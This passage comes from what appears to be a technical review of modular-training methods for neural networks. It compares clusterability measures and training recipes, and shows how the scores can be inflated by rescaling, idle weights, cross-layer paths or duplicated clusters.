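| 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| 9, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

In the second row, cancellation gives a perfect E score to a layer that the other three measures correctly rate as worse than chance. In the third row, C improves on the first row while Q and the n-cut get worse. C rises from 0.90 to 0.98 because one strong cluster accounts for nearly all the squared weight, and C does not correct for cluster volume or chance. The other cluster is now weak, and half of its edge strength leads out of it. This worsens the n-cut, which divides by each cluster's own volume. Q gets worse because a random arrangement would also put most of the weight inside the strong cluster.

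Golechha and colleagues rejected Q because its formula assumes that each weight is either 0 or 1, and they wanted a more continuous measure. The objection is weak because the version with absolute weights works for any matrix and changes smoothly wherever no weight is zero. They also cite a clustering method by Tsitsulin and colleagues that trains a graph neural network to optimize Q. The formula for Q in their appendix has misplaced factors of two, so it gives 1/(4k) instead of 0 for a square matrix of identical weights split into k equal clusters. This error doesn't affect their experiments, which use C.

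A better reason for leaving out the subtraction is that C serves a different purpose. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman looks for the best division of a network whose edges are given. Golechha and colleagues fix the division and let training change the edges, so no search could put every neuron into one cluster. The third row of the table shows what they lose by leaving out the subtraction.

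### The training recipe and its cost

Golechha and colleagues train their clustered networks in four steps:

1. Train on the task loss alone for some number of steps. They reasoned that this warm-up might let simple features form first, along with "winning tickets", which are small subnetworks that could learn the task by themselves. The length of the warm-up made no difference to the results, so they mostly skipped it.
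2. Choose the weight matrices to cluster and label the neurons on both sides of each. In most of the experiments the labels are arbitrary, with four blocks of neighbouring neurons of equal size.
3. Compute C for each chosen matrix, multiply the sum by λ, and combine it with the task loss.
4. Continue training on the combined loss.

In the 2024 version, the network trained for one epoch (one pass through the data), spectral clustering of its weights identified the clusters, and the network then trained for ten more epochs with the added term. Its clusterability score reached 0.99. In the CIFAR-10 network used in both papers, the clustered layer has 64 neurons on each side. Of its 4,096 weights, 1,024 are inside the four clusters and 3,072 are between them.

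Clustering a single matrix produces modules that are only one layer deep. Golechha and colleagues point out that deeper modules require each neuron to keep the same cluster label from one matrix to the next. If a neuron belongs to cluster 1 as an output of the first matrix and to cluster 3 as an input of the second, it carries information from cluster 1 into cluster 3, even when both matrices are perfectly block-diagonal.

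Computing the term takes a few arithmetic operations per weight, or O(n²) time for a matrix with n neurons on each side, compared with cubic time for the exact eigenvalues. Processing a batch of 64 examples, the batch size in the image experiments, already takes about 200 multiplications per weight in a fully connected layer, including those for the gradients, so the term should add no more than a few percent to the computation.

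Filan and colleagues had earlier tried a method that takes even less computation and changes only the initial weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of c random tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by a factor β below 1 and those between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). This keeps the average absolute weight the same. With four tags and β = 0.5, weights within clusters are multiplied by 2.5 and cross-cluster weights by 0.5, which gives a C of about 0.89 at the start of training. Training on the task loss can then rebuild the connections between clusters, whereas the term in C penalizes them at every step.

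### The sign and strength of the penalty

The third version of the 2025 paper gives the clusterability term a minus sign where it introduces the loss and a plus sign in the training recipe. If the term is C itself, only the minus sign fits the stated aim. The plus sign would be correct if the clusterability loss were −C or 1 − C, but the paper doesn't define it that way. The 2024 preprint has only a plus sign, in front of E, which is wrong for the same reason.

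With the wrong sign, training would drive C towards 0. This would be harmless with two clusters, because the inputs of cluster 1 would connect only to the outputs of cluster 2 and vice versa, so the clusters would still be separate, with the labels swapped. With four clusters, each group of inputs would stay connected to three groups of outputs. The trained networks in both papers reached high clusterability scores, so the code presumably had the right sign.

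The value of λ is also inconsistent. It is 40 in the text of the 2025 paper but 20 in the appendix's table of settings. The 2024 preprint also used 20, so the table may be left over from that version. Golechha and colleagues report that results were stable across various values of λ. The appendix has no link to the code, only a mention of a repository "to be added during de-anonymization".

Both values are large compared with cross-entropy, the usual task loss for classification, which is about 2.3 for a ten-class network that guesses evenly. Raising C from 0.25 to 1 in a single matrix lowers the total loss by 15 with λ = 20 and by 30 with λ = 40. Towards the end of training, raising C from 0.99 to 1 still lowers the loss by 0.2 or 0.4. An increase of 0.2 in cross-entropy means that the probability the network gives to the correct class falls by about 18% on a typical example. Cross-cluster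 weight will therefore remain only if removing it would substantially harm task performance. Adam may also explain part of the stability, because once the clusterability term dominates a weight's gradient, a larger λ hardly changes the size of Adam's steps.

### Weight decay and L1 penalties

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same percentage, so it has no direct effect on C. But it does reduce S. In plain gradient descent, the percentage by which the clusterability term changes each weight is proportional to λ/S, so halving S doubles the term's relative effect. The term's own updates are always at right angles to the weight matrix, treated as one long vector, so each step lengthens that vector slightly and raises S. Weight decay counteracts this growth. Golechha and colleagues used a weight decay of 1.0 for their modular-addition transformer. In the form usually combined with Adam,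 and with their learning rate of 0.001, this removes 0.1% of every weight per step, or about 18% over 200 steps if nothing else changes the weights.

When C is close to 1, the clusterability term works like weight decay on only the cross-cluster weights, because λ(1 − C) is λ/S times the sum of their squares. If a layer with 64 neurons on each side starts with weights drawn uniformly between −1/8 and 1/8, a common initialization, S is about 21. With λ = 20, the coefficient on the squared cross-cluster weights is then about 0.94. Filan and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00005 for ordinary L2 regularization, which penalizes all squared weights, so the clusterability term penalizes cross-cluster weights nearly 20,000 times more strongly.

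An L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. This makes it good at completely removing small weights, on which the clusterability term acts most weakly. The clusterability term could therefore shrink the cross-cluster weights, and the L1 penalty could remove what remains. With the values of λ and S above and the L1 strength that Filan and colleagues used, also 0.00005, the L1 penalty would push harder than the clusterability term only on cross-cluster weights smaller than about 0.00003. The L1 penalty would also shrink the weights inside clusters. Golechha and colleagues list no L1 penalty among their settings.

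The connection-length penalty from *Seeing is Believing* is an L1 penalty that takes location into account. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarizes the method as "L1 + Local + Swap". If we set the length to 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute cross-cluster weights. This penalty could remove those weights entirely, but unlike the term in C, it would also fall if training just scaled down the whole matrix.

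The "swap" part exchanges the positions of neurons when this shortens their connections, so the grouping can follow what the network has learned. Golechha and colleagues note that swapping takes a lot of computation, so it is done only at intervals during training. Their own method doesn't swap neurons. If the task requires a strong connection between two neurons with different labels, training can't relabel them, so it has to weaken that connection and rebuild its function inside a cluster.

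## How neurons are assigned to clusters

Computing the within-cluster share C requires a cluster label for every neuron on both sides of a weight matrix. Training on C never changes these labels, so they must be assigned some other way. Choosing the labels that maximize C would not work, because C is 1 for any weights if all the neurons have the same label. Even with a rule against that solution, an exhaustive search is infeasible, since there are about 10³⁸ ways to split two layers of 64 neurons into two clusters.

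### Spectral clustering of a single layer

Golechha and colleagues adapted the spectral clustering that Filan and colleagues used on whole networks so that it works on one weight matrix. They treat the matrix as a bipartite graph, in which every edge joins an input neuron to an output neuron. Their algorithm starts from a table A of similarities, with a row for each input neuron and a column for each output neuron:

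1. Divide each entry Aᵢⱼ by the square root of its row's sum and by the square root of its column's sum, so that a neuron doesn't stand out merely because all its connections are strong.
2. Find the k leading pairs of singular vectors. Each pair consists of one list of numbers for the input neurons and one for the output neurons, and the normalized table turns either list into a multiple of the other. The multiple is the singular value, and the leading pairs have the largest ones. Every neuron now has k numbers.
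3. Treat those k numbers as the coordinates of a point and run k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points around k centres. Do this once for the input neurons and once for the output neurons.

The singular vectors contain the same information as the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. If σ is a singular value of the normalized table, then 1 − σ is an eigenvalue of the bipartite graph's normalized Laplacian, so the largest singular values correspond to the smallest eigenvalues. For example, if a layer has two input and two output neurons, with weights of 3 within clusters and 1 between them, every row and column sums to 4. The normalized entries are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the singular values are 1 and 0.5. The first pair of singular vectors gives all four neurons the same number. The second pair separates the clusters correctly by giving the first input and first output neuron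 one sign and the other two neurons the opposite sign.

The printed algorithm lacks a step to match input clusters with output clusters. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, and because it runs separately on the two sides, input cluster 1 may belong with output cluster 2. In the example, C is 0.9 if the labels match and 0.1 if they don't. Running k-means once on the neurons of both sides together would prevent mismatches, as would trying every way of pairing the clusters (24 ways for four clusters) and keeping the best. The square roots require nonnegative row and column sums, so the code presumably uses the absolute values or squares of the weights, although the paper mentions only the weight matrix.

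Golechha and colleagues tried two kinds of similarity. The first is based on the weights, since they reasoned that strongly connected neurons belong together. The second is the average cosine similarity of the gradients during training, since weights that change together are probably part of the same circuit. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. On the CIFAR-10 network, the gradients gave somewhat better clusters than the weights, but C stayed close to chance with both and fell as the number of clusters rose.

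The 0.6 reported for two clusters can be compared with a chance level of 0.5 only if the clusters are equal in size, and k-means doesn't make them equal. If a fraction p of the neurons on each side is in the first cluster, then p² + (1 − p)² of the weights lie inside clusters. For a split of 72% to 28% this is 0.60, so random weights divided this unevenly could produce the same result. A comparison with shuffled weights would show how much of the 0.6 comes from the arrangement of the weights. In either case, the conclusion that ordinary training leaves this layer far from modular holds.

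Clustering each matrix separately also gives every hidden neuron between two matrices two labels, one from each. These labels may disagree, which rules out modules more than one layer deep. Filan and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering the graph of the whole network at once.

### Equal blocks fixed in advance

Golechha and colleagues (2025) use arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons instead of spectral clustering. They report that gradient-based clustering gives a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappears during training. They also chose the number of blocks, four, arbitrarily, and recommend choosing it to suit the task, possibly after trying several values.

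There is a good argument for this when training starts from random weights. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. As *Seeing is Believing* points out, the task loss and the most popular regularizers don't change either. Random initialization is also equally likely to produce either network.

Suppose training with one set of labels turns an initial network into a particular final network. If we rearrange the initial neurons and their labels in the same way, training goes through the same steps and produces the same final network, with its neurons rearranged. The two initial networks are equally likely, so any two sets of labels with the same cluster sizes lead to the same results with the same probabilities, apart from the order of the neurons. Assigning blocks of neighbouring neurons to each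 cluster only makes the results easier to plot.

The argument applies to labels chosen without looking at the weights. For a particular random start, spectral clustering could still find labels that suit it better than most. Golechha and colleagues report from their experiments that these labels make no difference in the end, but they give no figures for the trained networks. The finding is plausible, since the initial advantage is small and the clusterability term pushes C close to 1 anyway. The argument also takes the cluster sizes as given, so it doesn't imply that four equal blocks will suit a task with one large part and three small ones.

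In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered matrix is between two hidden layers, so the neurons on both sides are interchangeable. In other settings, the choice of cluster labels matters more.

A pretrained network has already divided its work among particular neurons, so a bad grouping can separate neurons that work together. Blocks of neighbouring neurons are still no worse than random groups. With four blocks, though, about three quarters of the squared weight that training built up connects different clusters, and fine-tuning has to remove most of it and rebuild its function within the clusters. Golechha and colleagues face this problem with their language models, which they fine-tune from existing weights. Assigning neurons to clusters based on those weights would reduce the damage, but probably not by much, because spectral methods find little clustering in ordinary trained networks.

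Input pixels aren't interchangeable either, because each has a fixed place in the image. An MNIST image has 28 rows of 28 pixels. Listing the pixels row by row and cutting the list into four equal blocks gives each cluster a horizontal strip seven rows high. A random division would give each cluster a quarter of the pixels, scattered across the image, which is enough for a coarse view of the whole digit. The way pixels are assigned would therefore limit what each cluster could learn.

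Each output neuron also has a fixed meaning, because it stands for a class, and its cluster determines which other classes it can share features with. *Seeing is Believing* trains a digit network whose neurons can swap places during training. The output neurons for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike. Splitting the ten digits in order into four clusters of two or three would always put 1 and 7 in different clusters.

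Transformers, the architecture of most language models, add another constraint. A transformer carries information about each piece of text in a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two entries of this list can be swapped only if every matrix that reads or writes them makes the same swap. Each entry must keep the same cluster label throughout the model, just as a hidden neuron between two clustered matrices must keep the same label in both. When the model starts from random weights, any single set of labels for the stream is as good as any other with the same cluster sizes. In a pretrained model, however, a division that suits one layer may be a poor fit for the next, and running spectral clustering on each layer separately would generally give a different division for each.

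### Learned soft assignments

The labels could also be learned. Since a label can't change in small steps, training would adjust a soft assignment instead. This gives each neuron k numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, one for how strongly the neuron belongs to each of the k clusters. Researchers who work on graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, have developed training objectives that use soft assignments to find clusters in a graph.

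*Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling* (2019) describes one such method, MinCutPool. Its objective, which *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) writes out in full, is

L = −Tr(SᵀAS)/Tr(SᵀDS) + ‖ SᵀS/‖SᵀS‖ − I/√k ‖.

Here S is the table of soft assignments, with a row for each node and a column for each cluster. A is the table of edge strengths, D has the degrees on its diagonal, and I has ones on its diagonal. Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If every node belongs entirely to one cluster, the first term is minus the fraction of edge strength inside clusters. SᵀS then has the cluster sizes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second term is 0 when those sizes are equal.

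The method by Tsitsulin and colleagues that optimizes Newman's Q is called DMoN, short for Deep Modularity Networks. Its objective is

L = −Q + (√k/n)·√(n₁² + … + nₖ²) − 1,

where n is the number of nodes, n₁ to nₖ are the columns' sums (the total assignment to each cluster), and Q is computed from the soft assignments. *Simplifying Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the parts as a term that pushes strongly connected nodes into the same cluster and a term that penalizes degenerate solutions.

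The table shows both objectives evaluated on the earlier four-neuron graph, where the edges a-b and c-d have strength 3 and b-c has strength 1. In the last row, every neuron belongs half to each cluster.

| Assignment | MinCutPool, first term | MinCutPool, second term | MinCutPool, total | DMoN, −Q | DMoN, balance penalty | DMoN, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | −0.86 | 0 | −0.86 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
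| All in one cluster | −1 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Half and half | −1 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MinCutPool's first term alone would rank both useless assignments above the correct division, since both score −1. A single cluster leaves no edges to cut, and with half-and-half assignments the halves cancel between the numerator and the denominator. Adding the second term makes the correct division score best. In DMoN, Q is already better for the correct division, and the penalty makes the score for collapse into a single cluster even worse. But the penalty depends only on cluster totals, which are equal for half-and-half assignments, so it is 0 in that case too. Only Q then separates the correct division from half-and-half assignments. The difference is a clear 0.36 in the example, but in a large network with random weights even the best division has a Q near 0, so changing the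 assignments barely improves the loss.

Both methods keep the graph's edges fixed. Training with a clusterability loss also changes the weights, which makes the two failures more serious. The obvious way to use soft assignments in this loss is to replace the test of whether neurons i and j have the same label with their overlap, sᵢ₁sⱼ₁ + … + sᵢₖsⱼₖ. If every neuron moves into cluster 1, all the overlaps are 1, and C reaches 1 without any change to the weights. If every neuron is split equally among the k clusters, all the overlaps are 1/k, so C is 1/k for any weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the overlap minus C, so it is zero. The gradient also gives the assignments no direction to move in, and DMoN's penalty would not discourage this state. Small random differences between the neurons would break the tie, but a penalty on undecided assignments, such as MinCutPool's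 second term, would be safer. Its strength would have to be tuned along with λ.

MinCutPool computes each node's cluster assignment from a description of the node and assumes that this description is a good starting point. Neurons in a weight graph have no such description, so a researcher would have to construct one from their weights or activations, or instead train k free numbers for each neuron.

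SplitNet, a 2017 method by Kim and colleagues, learns cluster assignments and weights together. It assigns each feature and each class to a group so that a large classifier can be split into parts that run in parallel.

### Positions instead of labels

Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, does without labels. It spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of length A and places successive layers a distance y apart. The training objective is

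total loss = task loss + λ(Σ d|w| + y Σ |b|),

where the first sum runs over all weights w and the second over all biases b. The length d of a connection is the distance between its two neurons along the line, plus y. In an experiment with A = 2 and y = 0.5, a connection straight to the next layer costs 0.5 per unit of weight, and one from end to end costs about 2.5. Every weight thus pays something, which makes the network sparse, and long connections pay up to five times as much, which draws connected neurons together. If A is 0, only the ordinary L1 penalty remains.

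Gradient descent on this loss can get stuck. Suppose two neurons at opposite ends of a layer each have a weight of 3 to the neuron at the far end of the next layer. Together, these connections cost 15. If the two neurons were swapped, the connections would cost 3 and the network would compute the same function, but gradient descent can reach that arrangement only by removing both connections and forming new ones, which would harm performance along the way. BIMT therefore swaps neurons directly. At regular intervals (every 200 training steps in most experiments), it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections. It then swaps each of the top-ranked neurons (30 per layer in several experiments) with whichever neuron in the layer lowers the connection cost the most, if any swap lowers it.

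In one test problem for BIMT, the network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from the inputs x₁ to x₄. BIMT produced two parallel modules, one connected only to x₂ and x₄ and the other only to x₁ and x₃. Fixed blocks of neighbouring inputs would have put x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, so both formulas would have needed inputs from both clusters. BIMT raised the test loss from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a different formula, in which one step builds on another, it raised the loss about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

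On MNIST, each layer was arranged in a plane to preserve the layout of the image, and the input pixels were not allowed to swap positions. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, so the number of mistakes rose by about a third.

The method has drawbacks as a way of finding clusters. It returns a layout, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark identify the modules by eye, in drawings where thicker lines show larger weights and the weakest connections are too thin to see. The layout is also sensitive to the initial weights. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights of a network for modular addition (addition in which the sum wraps around, here at 59), the modules stayed mostly in place, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different.

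Modules that look separate can still depend on each other. The modular-addition network had three modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, but it seems more likely that each module supplies evidence the other two lack, because removing one of three voters usually doesn't change the majority.

### Random tags at initialization

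The tagging method of Filan and colleagues takes the least computation. It strengthens the initial weights between hidden neurons with the same random tag and multiplies the rest by a factor β. It doesn't tag pixels or outputs, so it divides only the hidden neurons, which are interchangeable.

For their fully connected networks, they chose ten tags and β = 0.6 to balance performance against clusterability. These values multiply weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 and all others by 0.6, so C between hidden layers is about 0.87 at the start of training. For convolutional networks, they kept ten tags but used β = 0.8, which changes the factors to 2.8 and 0.8 and lowers the starting C to about 0.58. The table compares these networks with ones that started from ordinary random weights.

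| Network and data | Pruned | n-cut, ordinary start | n-cut, tagged start | Mean n-cut of shuffles, tagged start | Tagged networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy, ordinary / tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | no | 10.024 | 8.718 | 10.065 | 5 of 5 | 98.0% / 97.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | yes | 8.880 | 5.750 | 9.200 | 5 of 5 | 98.4% / 98.3% |
| Fully connected, clothing | no | 9.884 | 8.746 | 10.022 | 5 of 5 | 89.1% / 89.2% |
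| Fully connected, clothing | yes | 8.687 | 6.265 | 9.065 | 5 of 5 | 89.4% / 89.3% |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | no | 10.687 | 10.528 | 10.658 | 5 of 5 | 99.2% / 99.1% |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | yes | 10.462 | 10.148 | 10.001 | 0 of 5 | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Small convolutional, clothing | no | 10.643 | 10.574 | 10.662 | 5 of 5 | 92.2% / 92.1% |
| Small convolutional, clothing | yes | 10.377 | 10.357 | 10.034 | 0 of 5 | 92.2% / 92.3% |

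The effect is large in the fully connected networks. After pruning on MNIST, about 48% of edge ends lead out of their cluster, compared with 74% after an ordinary start, with practically the same accuracy. The n-cut is 3.45 below that of the shuffles. With the eigenvalue penalty, the corresponding gap was 0.80 and the networks lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, but the comparison is rough because those networks were much smaller and used coarser images. The n-cut also doesn't measure whether the clusters in the trained network still match the original tags.

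Pruning probably helps because it removes the smallest weights, and weights between neurons with different tags start out nearly eight times smaller than the others. With ten tags, about a tenth of the weights between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, which happens to match the tenth of all weights that pruning keeps.

In the small convolutional networks, the tags lower the n-cut by at most 0.31, and after pruning no network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The same was true, before and after pruning, of the five larger convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. But the convolutional networks also had the weaker starting bias, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of β.

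## How the loss can fall without the computation separating

C and the n-cut depend only on the weights, and very different weights can compute the same function. Training can therefore improve the score without making the clusters less dependent on one another. It can also separate the clusters in one matrix and mix them in the next, split off a few neurons that hardly matter, or create several parallel copies of the same computation.

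### Rescaling a neuron

The networks in these experiments mostly use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by that factor without changing the function the network computes. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this a rescaling symmetry.

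Suppose a layer has two inputs and two hidden neurons, with one of each in cluster 1 and one of each in cluster 2. Hidden neuron 1 reads only the input in its own cluster, with weight 1. Hidden neuron 2 reads both inputs with weight 1. Two of the three squared weights lie inside clusters, so C = 2/3. If we multiply neuron 2's incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10, neuron 2 still depends equally on both inputs, but

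C = (1 + 0.01)/(1 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.990.

This works because C is an average of the neurons' within-cluster shares (here 1 and 0.5), weighted by each neuron's total squared incoming weight. Let cⱼ be the share of neuron j, sⱼ its total squared incoming weight and S the total for the matrix. Increasing all of neuron j's incoming weights by a small fraction ε changes C by 2εsⱼ(cⱼ − C)/S. The clusterability term therefore favours shrinking the incoming weights of any neuron whose share is below C. Removing a connection that the task needs raises the task loss, but rescaling doesn't, so rescaling is most useful for lowering the total loss where real separation would raise the task loss most.

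Weight decay opposes the large outgoing weights, but at ordinary strengths it is far too weak to prevent the rescaling. If neuron 2 has a single outgoing weight of 1, the rescaling adds about 0.005 to an L2 penalty with the coefficient that Filan and colleagues used, while the rise in C lowers the loss by 6.5 when λ = 20. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling does affect later training, by changing how fast the incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. In the example, plain gradient descent on the task loss would change neuron 2's incoming weights 100 times as fast, in percentage terms, as before the rescaling.

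Filan and colleagues anticipated the problem. After every training step, their algorithm does the following for each hidden neuron:

1. Compute the norm of its incoming weights and bias, meaning the square root of their summed squares.
2. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2/norm, which makes the new norm √2. They chose this value to keep the benefits of a standard initialization for ReLU networks.
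3. Multiply the outgoing weights by norm/√2, so that the function stays the same.

With zero biases, the algorithm gives neuron 1 an incoming weight of √2. It gives neuron 2 two incoming weights of 1, whether they were 1 or 0.1 before. Both versions of the network then have C = (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, the unweighted average of the two neurons' shares. A neuron with a large bias would have less weight in this average, because the bias takes up part of the fixed norm and C doesn't include it.

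The training recipe of Golechha and colleagues has no normalization step, and their image classifiers use ReLU without biases. Each hidden neuron can therefore be rescaled without changing the network's output, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes. Training could raise C by adjusting the scales of the 128 hidden neurons that the clustered CIFAR-10 matrix connects. Normalizing the trained weights and computing C again would show how much of the reported separation came from scale.

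### Weights that carry no signal

Even when the scale is fixed, the loss can still fall through changes to weights that have no effect on the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two ways to add such weights. One is to insert a hidden neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. The other is to change the input weights in directions in which the data are always zero, such as the weights from a corner pixel that is black in every image. The table shows both applied to the example, and all four networks compute the same function on the data.

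| Version of the network | C | C after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2's inputs × 0.1, outputs × 10 | 0.990 | 0.75 |
| Original plus an idle neuron that reads its own cluster with weight 10 | 0.990 | 0.83 |
| Original, but neuron 2 also reads an always-zero input in its own cluster with weight 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

In the last row, normalization makes the score even more misleading. Training could move towards these solutions, since the clusterability term makes every inside weight grow and the task loss has no gradient with respect to a weight that carries no signal. Weight decay would counteract the growth.

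A better measure would use the signals themselves. Each neuron's share could be computed by multiplying every squared weight by the variance of its input, which removes inputs that are always zero. Each share would then need to be weighted by a quantity that rescaling can't change. One candidate comes from *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which ranks neurons for pruning by the variance of a neuron's activation times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The variance alone wouldn't work, because rescaling can put the neurons in any order by variance. The resulting measure gives 0.667 for all four networks if the example's two active inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and the two original neurons have equal outgoing weights before rescaling. However, it requires running the network on data.

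### Rescaling in transformers

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that the rescaling symmetry requires a positively homogeneous activation function, meaning that scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in the language model GPT-2, meets this condition only approximately. For an input of 1, a GELU neuron outputs 0.84, but multiplying its incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 changes its contribution to 0.54. For an input of 10, the same rescaling changes the contribution from 10 to 8.4. Rescaling a GELU neuron therefore changes the network's function, so the task loss can limit how far training shrinks the neuron's incoming weights.

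However, GPT-2 has an exact rescaling symmetry elsewhere. Before each of its MLP blocks (small networks that process each word's position separately), layer normalization standardizes the entries of the residual stream, then multiplies each by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If we multiply one entry's gain and offset by 10 and divide the weights that multiply it by 10, the block's neurons receive exactly the same input. Whatever the activation function, this rescaling can change the C of an MLP input matrix, one of the kinds of matrix that Golechha and colleagues penalized.

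Filan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in convolutional networks that use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel over a batch of examples. They divided the weights by the channel's running standard deviation and multiplied them by its gain before building the graph. Multiplying the gains into the MLP input matrix before computing C would do the same for a transformer. The calculation can omit the standard deviation in layer normalization, because it is the same for all entries at a given position and cancels in C.

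### Paths around the penalized matrix

Golechha and colleagues compute C for one matrix at a time, so even a perfect score doesn't measure what happens before or after that matrix. In their CIFAR-10 network, the clustered matrix holds 4,096 of 271,424 parameters. The fully connected matrix before it has 262,144 weights, and each of its 64 outputs, which are the inputs to the clustered matrix, can depend on the whole image. All four clusters can therefore receive the same information.

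In a transformer, signals can also cross between clusters and later return to a penalized matrix. For example, a residual stream might have two entries, the first in cluster A and the second in cluster B, with values 3 and 0 at some word. This example ignores layer normalization for now.

1. In the first MLP block, a neuron in cluster A reads entry 1 with weight 1, so its activation is 3.
2. The block's output matrix, which has no penalty in this example, adds that activation to entry 2 with weight 1. Both entries are now 3.
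3. In the next MLP block, a neuron in cluster B reads entry 2 with weight 1, so its activation is also 3.

Both input matrices are block-diagonal, with C = 1. But if we silence the cluster A neuron in the first block, the activation of the cluster B neuron in the second block drops from 3 to 0. Someone who studied cluster B alone would see it respond to a signal with no apparent source.

Penalizing the output matrices closes this route, but clusters can still mix through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. An attention head can read entry 1 at one word and add the result to entry 2 at a later word. Even if all of its matrices are block-diagonal, a head that spans several clusters still mixes them. A score for each word determines which words the head reads from, and this score adds up contributions from all the clusters in the head, so each cluster affects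 where the others get their information. Assigning each head to only one cluster would prevent this.

Layer normalization lets clusters affect each other even when no weights connect them, because it divides every entry by the standard deviation of the whole stream. Suppose cluster A has the entries 2 and −2, and cluster B has 1 and −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so cluster B's entries become 0.63 and −0.63. If cluster A's entries triple, the standard deviation rises to 4.30, and cluster B's entries become 0.23 and −0.23. The clusters affect each other only through the shared mean and standard deviation, and normalizing each cluster separately would remove this effect. The modular-addition transformer that Golechha and colleagues trained has no layer normalization, so it avoids this problem.

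An n-cut of the full weight graph covers every weight matrix in a fully connected network, so it would count the weights that form such a detour. It covers less of the convolutional networks because their graphs leave out some layers.

### Tiny clusters

Dividing by volume stops the n-cut from rewarding the removal of a single neuron, but a small group can still split off if its neurons are connected mainly to each other. Suppose two neurons share an edge of strength 1 and are joined to the rest of a large network only by an edge of strength 0.001. The pair has a volume of 2.001, so its term in the n-cut is about 0.0005. The term for the rest of the network is smaller still. With eleven such pairs and everything else in a twelfth cluster, the n-cut is about 0.006, whereas the MNIST networks usually score around 9 or 10. Strengths of 0.01 and 0.00001 would give each pair the same term, since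 it depends only on their ratio.

Filan and colleagues occasionally got near-zero n-cuts when they trained with L2 regularization, which they attributed to small groups of neurons that were effectively disconnected from the rest of the network. L2 regularization probably produces such groups by pushing unused weights close to zero but not exactly to zero. Pruning makes weights exactly zero, and Filan and colleagues remove any neuron whose weights are all zero, but a neuron with tiny weights stays in the graph.

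They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt the low values misrepresented most of the network. That judgement seems right, but choosing which networks to keep by their n-cut biases the average for L2 regularization. Removing the small groups and measuring the rest of each network would have kept every network in the sample.

The eigenvalue penalty has the same weakness. Three such pairs and the rest of the network form four clusters with an n-cut of about 0.0015. The penalty can't exceed this n-cut, so it is almost zero even though nearly all of the network is still in one cluster.

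Fixed equal blocks avoid the problem because training can't change the size of a cluster. With four blocks in a layer of 64 neurons, each cluster always has 16 neurons on each side. But C can still be high because one block holds nearly all the squared weight, in which case the other 48 neurons may contribute little and the layer may act much like a 16-neuron network. Reporting each block's total squared weight alongside C would reveal this. Normalizing the incoming weights would prevent it when biases are zero, since the output neurons of each block would then have the same total squared incoming weight.

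### Copies

Even complete separation in every matrix would not show that the clusters do different jobs. *Not all solutions are created equal* points out that a network's function doesn't change if we duplicate a hidden neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. The same can be done with a whole network. Suppose we make four copies of a small classifier with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and no biases, feed them all the same image, and give each copy a quarter of the original output weights. The combined network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the matrix between them is block-diagonal, so C = 1 even though all four clusters do the same job.

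Every cluster in this network does the entire task. Running one cluster alone divides all the class scores by four, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Silencing one cluster doesn't change the ranking either. Studying a single cluster would be enough to understand the network, but the clusters don't divide the computation into simpler parts. The copies might also be hard to spot in the weights, because we can reorder and rescale the neurons in each one without changing what it computes.

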